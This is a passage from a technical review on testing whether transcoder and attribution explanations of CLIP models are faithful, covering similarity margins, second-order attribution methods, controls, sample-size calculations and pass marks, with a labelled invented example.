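Mao and colleagues found small margins when they tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on 400 photographs from Flickr30K, pairing each one's correct caption with a wrong caption that differed in a single attribute or relation. CLIP chose correctly for 86 per cent of the photographs, with an average margin of 0.0248. When the researchers masked much of each photograph but kept the decisive detail, accuracy fell to 71 per cent and the margin to 0.0079. A simple classifier reading the same embeddings could still detect the detail almost as well as before (its average precision fell from 84.6 to 80.3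 per cent). The embeddings therefore still contained the information, but CLIP's ranking no longer reflected it reliably.

A rough calculation shows what a transcoder's error could do to margins of this size. In the icon study, replacing all the MLP blocks gave CLIP embeddings an average cosine of 0.923 with the originals. An embedding with that cosine can be written as 0.923q + 0.385u, where u has length one and is at right angles to q. The new margin is

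0.923 × old margin + 0.385⟨u, y₁ − y₂⟩.

Suppose the two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and u points in a random direction in 512 dimensions. The chance that the captions swap places is about 0.1 per cent with a margin of 0.0248, and about 17 per cent with a margin of 0.0079. If 20 wrong captions were within that smaller margin and the swaps were independent, at least one would overtake the right caption 98 per cent of the time. The swaps aren't independent, though, because an error in the query shifts the scores of similar captions together. Real errors also aren't random, and their effect could well be worse if they lie in directions that distinguish captions.

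Classification can miss this kind of damage. Mao and colleagues started with queries that CLIP matched correctly and whose category a fixed classifier could identify from the embedding. They masked half of each image query or deleted half the words of each text query. For between 22 and 31 per cent of the queries, the classifier could still identify the category, but CLIP no longer ranked the correct match first. The damage came from incomplete queries, not a transcoder, but a transcoder that preserved categories and blurred finer distinctions would produce the same pattern.

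### Second-order explanations of CLIP

Most attribution methods give each patch or word one number. A similarity score depends on how the two inputs match, so a better explanation gives a number to each *pair*, such as the word "dog" and a particular patch. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) introduced BiLRP, an early method of this kind. It passes credit backwards through pairs of neurons until it reaches pairs of input features.

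Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived another for CLIP. Let f(a, b) be the similarity of image a and caption b, and let r and s be a black image and a string of padding tokens. The method explains

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, s) + f(r, s).

It moves in small steps from r to a and from s to b, averages each encoder's Jacobian along the way, and multiplies the two averages. The resulting table of contributions sums to the expression above, apart from numerical error. It sums to the similarity itself only if the black image and the padding have a similarity of about zero with everything, which is an assumption about the model. Margins require a weaker assumption. For two captions b₁ and b₂, the terms f(a, s) and f(r, s) cancel, leaving only the margin and the black image's own margin between the two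 captions, which is easy to measure.

In a deletion test on the original CLIP, Moeller and colleagues removed image patches in order of attribution while keeping the caption fixed. The area under the similarity curve was 16.3, compared with 20.5 for a random order (lower is better). None of the four other methods did clearly better than random.

They also tested hard negatives by replacing one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one. On captions written from templates, similarity fell in 89.1 per cent of pairs, but the attribution between the object's name and its place in the image fell in only 74.1 per cent. In at least 15 per cent of pairs, then, similarity fell but the attribution did not. That isn't necessarily a failure of the method, because changing one word also changes how CLIP encodes the others. On a smaller set of COCO captions, both figures were 95.2 per cent.

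Another result shows how hard it is to judge attributions on unfamiliar data. For a CLIP model trained on LAION, a huge collection of web images, the patch with the highest attribution fell inside the human-drawn box around the named object 63.3 per cent of the time on COCO. Fine-tuning on COCO raised this to 83.2 per cent. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the original model generalises poorly. They may be right, but the lower score could also occur if the model used the object and the attribution missed it.

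Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, took a different approach. They hide random sets of patches and words, record CLIP's similarity each time, and fit

similarity ≈ constant + a term for each visible token + a term for each visible pair.

Each token stays visible with probability p. A high p keeps the inputs closer to normal images and captions. CLIP encodes images and texts separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions give a million similarity scores from 2,000 encodings. But an image processed by ViT-B/16 and a 30-token caption have 25,425 possible token pairs, so for larger inputs the method fits only the most promising pairs.

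Baniecki and colleagues' main faithfulness test checks whether an explanation can correctly rank masked inputs by similarity. Rival methods reached a rank correlation of only about 0.5. Moeller and colleagues' method also did poorly when tokens were removed from the image and caption together, probably because it leaves out single tokens and pairs on the same side. But it did best in a test that combines four photographs into one image and checks whether explanations match each word to the right photograph. It scored 0.92, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for Baniecki and colleagues' new method and 0.28 for a leading method that gives each token a single number. This test measures agreement with what people expect, so it is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

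To test transcoders, researchers could use either method to explain the original model and the replacement model on the same query and candidates. Comparing the explanations would show whether both models rely on the same pairs of words and patches.

### Sparse features and similarity

Roberts and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the final embeddings of six vision models. To measure a feature's importance to the similarity of two images, they subtracted the feature from the first embedding and recorded the drop in similarity, did the same for the second, and added the two drops. If the similarity score is an inner product and the reconstruction is perfect, the importances of all features add up to exactly twice the score. If the reconstructions of embeddings a₁ and a₂ have errors e₁ and e₂, the total is lower than twice the score by ⟨e₁, a₂⟩ + ⟨a₁, e₂⟩.

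The explanations were tested with a linear regression trained to predict the similarity of two images from 1,500 feature importances. It reached an R-squared of 0.94 on cosine similarity, compared with 0.74 using a gradient method and 0.88 using the product of the two images' feature activations. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the importances nearly add up to twice the similarity score by construction, so a regression should be able to recover it. A good fit also doesn't show that any single importance is right, because the regression can reweight them.

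Their comparison of ways to remove a concept is more useful for designing tests. On images made of four small photographs, subtracting a feature from the embedding produced less unusual embeddings than covering a photograph with grey, black, blur or noise. For DINOv2, the average unusualness score was 0.65 after subtraction and between 1.06 and 1.71 after covering.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that searching with only the top five features kept 97.7 per cent of retrieval quality in one medical model. Quality is the average similarity, measured with the full embedding, between the query and the five images retrieved. In a gallery of similar scans, a search could score well without returning any of the five images that a search with the full embedding would return. Images chosen at random from the gallery would have been a helpful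 baseline.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) found that aligning image and text features after training improved searches for images containing a chosen object. An image feature and a text feature with the same name may therefore contribute less to a similarity score than expected, so researchers should compute their inner product instead of assuming they match.

### Comparing two rankings

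The simplest test gives the original and replacement models the same queries and compares their rankings. Rank correlation over the whole gallery is a poor measure by itself. If the top ten results in a gallery of 5,000 swapped places with the next ten, the rank correlation would still be 0.9999999, but a user who looked at only the first ten results would see none of the original ones.

Top-k overlap is the share of the original model's top k results that the replacement also returns, so it measures what the user sees. Using this measure, Mao and colleagues found that masking 75 per cent of an image's context left only 10.2 per cent of its original 15 nearest images in the results. Overlap counts a swap between two near-identical photographs the same as a swap between a dog and a car. The drop in the results' average score, as computed by the original model, separates harmless swaps from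 serious ones.

Recall, the usual measure of retrieval quality, can fail to show changes in individual results, just as accuracy can. Mao and colleagues' method for repairing damaged queries corrected 23 per cent of CLIP's wrong first results on Flickr30K but made 5 per cent of the right ones wrong.

Researchers can also use the replacement model to compute the query embedding, the gallery embeddings or both. Each choice can hide a different error. The table omits the final rescaling and assumes that all queries and gallery items are images.

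| Transcoder's error | Query replaced | Gallery replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same vector to every embedding | Order can change | Order stays the same | Order can change |
| Rotates every embedding in the same way | Order can change | Order can change | Order stays the same |
| Differs from image to image | Order can change | Order can change | Order can change |

In the first row, adding a vector b to every gallery embedding changes each candidate's score by the same amount, ⟨q, b⟩, so the ranking stays the same. In the second row, rotating both the query and gallery embeddings preserves every angle. A test that replaces only the gallery, or always replaces both sides together, could therefore miss a consistent error.

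Errors in the gallery can also reorder near-duplicates much more easily than errors in the query. An error e in the query changes the margin between two candidates by ⟨e, y₁ − y₂⟩, which is small when the candidates are almost the same, whereas errors in the gallery can differ between the candidates. With text queries, only the gallery side has transcoders, and this is the case to test.

Removal tests should use hard negatives, because easy ones have margins too large for a single feature to matter. Mao and colleagues provide a good example to follow. On the 400 masked photographs, they weakened each embedding along the direction for the attribute or relation that separated the two captions. CLIP's accuracy fell from 71 to 54.5 per cent, close to chance. Turning the embedding by the same angle in a random direction left accuracy at 69.5 per cent, and weakening an unrelated attribute left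 it at 70 per cent.

A version for transcoders would choose the feature that contributes most to the margin, remove it from both the original and the replacement model, and compare the changes in the margin. The most informative control is a feature like layer A in the example, which contributes a lot to both scores but almost nothing to their difference. If the attribution is right, removing this feature should lower both scores without changing their order. If the order changes in the original model but not in the replacement, the feature has an indirect effect that the transcoder misses.

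## A test plan with controls, sample sizes and pass marks

Comparing outputs takes one extra run per image, while intervening on individual steps takes many. It therefore makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest runs and stop at the first failure.

| Stage | What a failure rules out | What a pass permits one to say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim, the kind of shift and the readout | Testing, if no result could contradict the claim | Nothing yet |
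| 2. Compare the outputs of the original and replacement models | Using the transcoder as a substitute for the model on these images and this readout | The two models nearly always give the same output here |
| 3. Measure the error share and the relative squared error | Reading the attribution as an account of the MLP outputs | The attribution covers most of each MLP output |
| 4. Remove the credited features or layers from the original model | The claim that the output depends on them more than on others | The output does depend on them |
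| 5. Intervene on the claimed steps in the original model | The claimed route | At least part of the effect takes this route |

Stage 1 should state a claim specific enough to test. One such claim is that, on blurred photographs of animals, removing the outline features at layer 6 lowers the score of the label CLIP chose more than removing other equally active features does. "Layer 6 matters for animals" is too vague. Stage 1 should also specify which blocks and tokens the transcoders will replace.

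A failure at stage 2 or 3 is a failure of the transcoder. CLIP may still use the outline features, which a direct experiment on CLIP could show. Failures at stages 4 and 5 are evidence against the claim itself, unless CLIP has a second route to the same answer. Stage 4 should therefore include an insertion test as well as a deletion test.

When a claim names particular connections, the test should keep or cut exactly those. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping all the outgoing connections of each component in a language model circuit, instead of only the selected ones, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

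### Controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example from a language model with random weights. A simple classifier reading the model's activations could predict the sentiment of film reviews to some extent, although the model had learned nothing about sentiment. The classifier could do this because the activations still carried information about the words.

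The equivalent control for transcoders is to randomise CLIP's weights, train a transcoder on the resulting activations and compute the layer shares. If these shares resemble those from the trained CLIP, they probably reflect the architecture or the transcoder more than what CLIP has learned.

To test layer shares, researchers can remove each of the 12 source layers in turn. This covers the random and lowest-ranked layers that the published test left out. If the ranking were meaningless, removing the top-ranked layer would still do the most damage on about one image in 12. A second round should scale every removal to the same length, so that the size of the change can't explain the damage.

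A shuffled decoder gives each feature another feature's dictionary column and leaves the encoder unchanged. The same features fire at the same strengths, so feature names and heat maps don't change. This control catches evidence that depends only on when features fire, not on what they add to the output. The control is easy to beat on output agreement, though, because the shuffle ruins the reconstruction.

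A harder control trains an encoder to work with a fixed random dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried this with autoencoders on language models, but not with transcoders. One of their tests edits one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a normal autoencoder scored 0.72 and one with a fixed random dictionary scored 0.55. At layer 19, the scores were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.49.

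Their most striking result is less convincing. An autoencoder whose columns had to stay close to their random starting directions scored 0.73, slightly above the normal autoencoder. But the constraint only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still allows a column to have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). This autoencoder could therefore learn a great deal, so the fully fixed dictionary is the better control.

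Comparing per-layer with cross-layer transcoders reveals skipped steps and credit that depends on the design. Training each version with several random seeds reveals results that depend on one training run. In the editing test, the normal autoencoder's score had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across three seeds, so a single run of each type could easily have reversed the order of 0.72 and 0.73. The accuracy tables from Chatzoudis and colleagues give one figure for each transcoder, with no spread across seeds. Testing more images can't supply that spread, because it only makes the result for the same transcoder more precise.

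Graphs that differ between seeds don't necessarily describe different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words generally also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Two transcoders with different graphs may likewise predict CLIP's responses equally well. Claims about specific numbers need closer agreement between seeds. If layer 3 has a share of 0.4 with one seed and 0.1 with another, the results don't support a claim that it supplies 40 per cent of the output.

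The plan also needs a positive control, which is a known failure that the tests should detect. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules using different components and confirmed that their method could tell the two apart. Researchers could delete the dog features from a good transcoder and check that it then fails the tests on dog images.

### How many images

Suppose a transcoder changes 10 per cent of CLIP's answers on familiar photographs, about the rate for [CLS] on CIFAR-100, and researchers want to detect a rise to 15 per cent on sketches. For two independent sets of images, each set needs approximately

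n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two flip rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the power of the test). Here

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = 682,

or about 680 images in each set. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent would take about 3,800 in each, and a rise from 35 to 40 per cent about 1,470.

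The test on blurred photographs needs fewer images because each blurred photograph can be compared with its clean version. If 5 per cent of photographs flip only when clean, 10 per cent only when blurred and 5 per cent in both versions, the flip rates are again 10 per cent for clean photographs and 15 per cent for blurred ones, but about 470 photographs are enough.

In segmentation, patches from the same image tend to fail together, so counting them as separate images would be a mistake. At 49 patches each, 680 images have 33,320 patches. If errors within an image have a correlation of 0.2, those patches carry only as much information as 33,320 / (1 + 48 × 0.2), or about 3,140, independent patches.

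Resampling by image accounts for this without an estimate of the correlation. Researchers draw 680 images at random from the set, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results gives a confidence interval. Each draw must keep together all the patches of an image, the clean and blurred versions of a photograph, and all its captions.

Testing two kinds of shift on three readouts means six comparisons with familiar images. If the comparisons were independent and nothing had changed, testing each at the 5 per cent level would give a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent level by six, which raises the number of images needed in each set from 680 to about 1,050.

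The correction also raises the number of random controls a removal test needs. If removing the credited features does more damage than each of 20 random removals, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Reaching the corrected level for six comparisons takes 119 random removals. The stages within one combination of images and readout need no correction, because a claim has to pass all of them.

### Setting the pass marks

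Researchers have not agreed on pass marks for these tests. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, notes that there is no consensus even on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. Researchers therefore choose their own marks. Žukowska, for example, set pruning thresholds so that circuits kept more than 80 per cent of the original performance.

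A pass mark is easy to meet if it is chosen after the results are known. In their supplement, Chatzoudis and colleagues support their conclusion about faithfulness with a KL divergence below 0.035 and a CKA above 0.94 (CKA measures how similarly two models arrange a set of images). The measured values were 0.034 and 0.948 with [CLS] replaced in all 12 blocks, so these limits seem to be descriptions of the results rather than pass marks set in advance. Chatzoudis and colleagues give no limit for the flip rate.

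*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes three formal tests, with adjustable pass marks, for circuits in language models. They check whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model fails without it, and whether it has unnecessary connections. Two circuits built into a network by hand passed all three tests, which makes them a useful positive control. Four circuits discovered in trained models passed only three of the 12 tests run on them (three per circuit).

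The test of equal performance has two weaknesses that a transcoder test should avoid. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are equivalent, so a small sample makes passing easier. With 50 images in each set, the test would miss a rise in flip rate from 10 to 15 per cent almost nine times in ten. A pass should require the whole confidence interval to be on the right side of the pass mark. The test also counts how often the circuit and the model outperform each other, so a circuit that did much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass.

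A single pass mark probably can't suit every use. A flip rate of 15 per cent may be acceptable for choosing images that a person will then inspect, but not for explaining a diagnosis. CLIP's own stability gives a reasonable lower limit for this rate. If shifting the crop by a few pixels changes CLIP's label on 4 per cent of photographs, demanding a flip rate of 1 per cent from the transcoder would be unreasonable. In removal tests, a trained transcoder should at least clearly beat a fixed random dictionary used as a control.

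Researchers can choose the pass marks using a small pilot set, publish them, and then run the full test on new images. Exploratory work doesn't need pass marks, but any claim from it needs testing on images not used to form it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend judging each measure separately instead of giving one overall verdict. Researchers should also report the measurements alongside the verdicts, because a "pass" alone doesn't show how close a result was to the mark.

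### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. The claim is that outline features at layer 6 support CLIP's output for images of animals, partly through the MLP block at layer 10. Each image set has 1,000 images, and the researchers published these marks in advance:

- **Changed outputs:** at most 15 per cent. For classification these are labels, for segmentation the labels of the animal's patches, and for retrieval the first results.
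- **Relative squared error:** at most 0.25 on the tokens that the readout uses.
- **Removal:** removing the outline features from CLIP lowers the margin at least twice as much as removing equally active random features.
- **Route:** holding the MLP output at layer 10 at its original value prevents at least 25 per cent of that fall.

The researchers correct the confidence intervals for multiple comparisons across the nine cells, because anyone could quote a single favourable cell. Each cell lists the results in the order of the pass marks, up to the point where testing stopped.

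| Images | Class | Segmentation | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 6%, 0.10, 4.1, 45%: passes | 8%, 0.12, 3.5, 40%: passes | 9%, 0.10, 3.3, 38%: passes |
| Blurred photographs | 9%, 0.14, 3.2, 41%: passes | 11%, 0.16, 1.1: fails on removal | 12%, 0.14, 2.9, 11%: fails on route |
| Pencil sketches | 11%, 0.19, 3.0, 36%: passes | 34%: fails on changed outputs | 14%: undecided |

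If the result holds for every training seed, the researchers can write:

> In this CLIP network, outline features at layer 6 support the label given to an animal in familiar photographs, in photographs blurred at this strength and in pencil sketches, partly through the MLP block at layer 10. In familiar photographs, they also support the animal's segmentation and the first retrieval result, partly through the same block. In blurred photographs, they support the first retrieval result, but less than a quarter of the effect passes through that block.

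They can't claim that CLIP recognises animals by their outlines, because they haven't tested other cues such as texture. They also can't claim that the attributions are robust to blur. When segmenting blurred photographs, the replacement model agreed well with CLIP, but removing the outline features did hardly more damage than removing random ones. The attribution was therefore wrong, and testing only output agreement would have missed the error.

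The transcoder is too inaccurate on sketch segmentation to support any attribution. The result for sketch retrieval is undecided because the interval around 14 per cent, from 11.2 to 16.8 per cent, includes the pass mark. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side would take about 7,800 queries.

Existing transcoders might fail at stage 2, even on familiar photographs. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Chatzoudis and colleagues, replacing [CLS] in every block would meet the 15 per cent mark, but replacing the patch tokens in every block would not.
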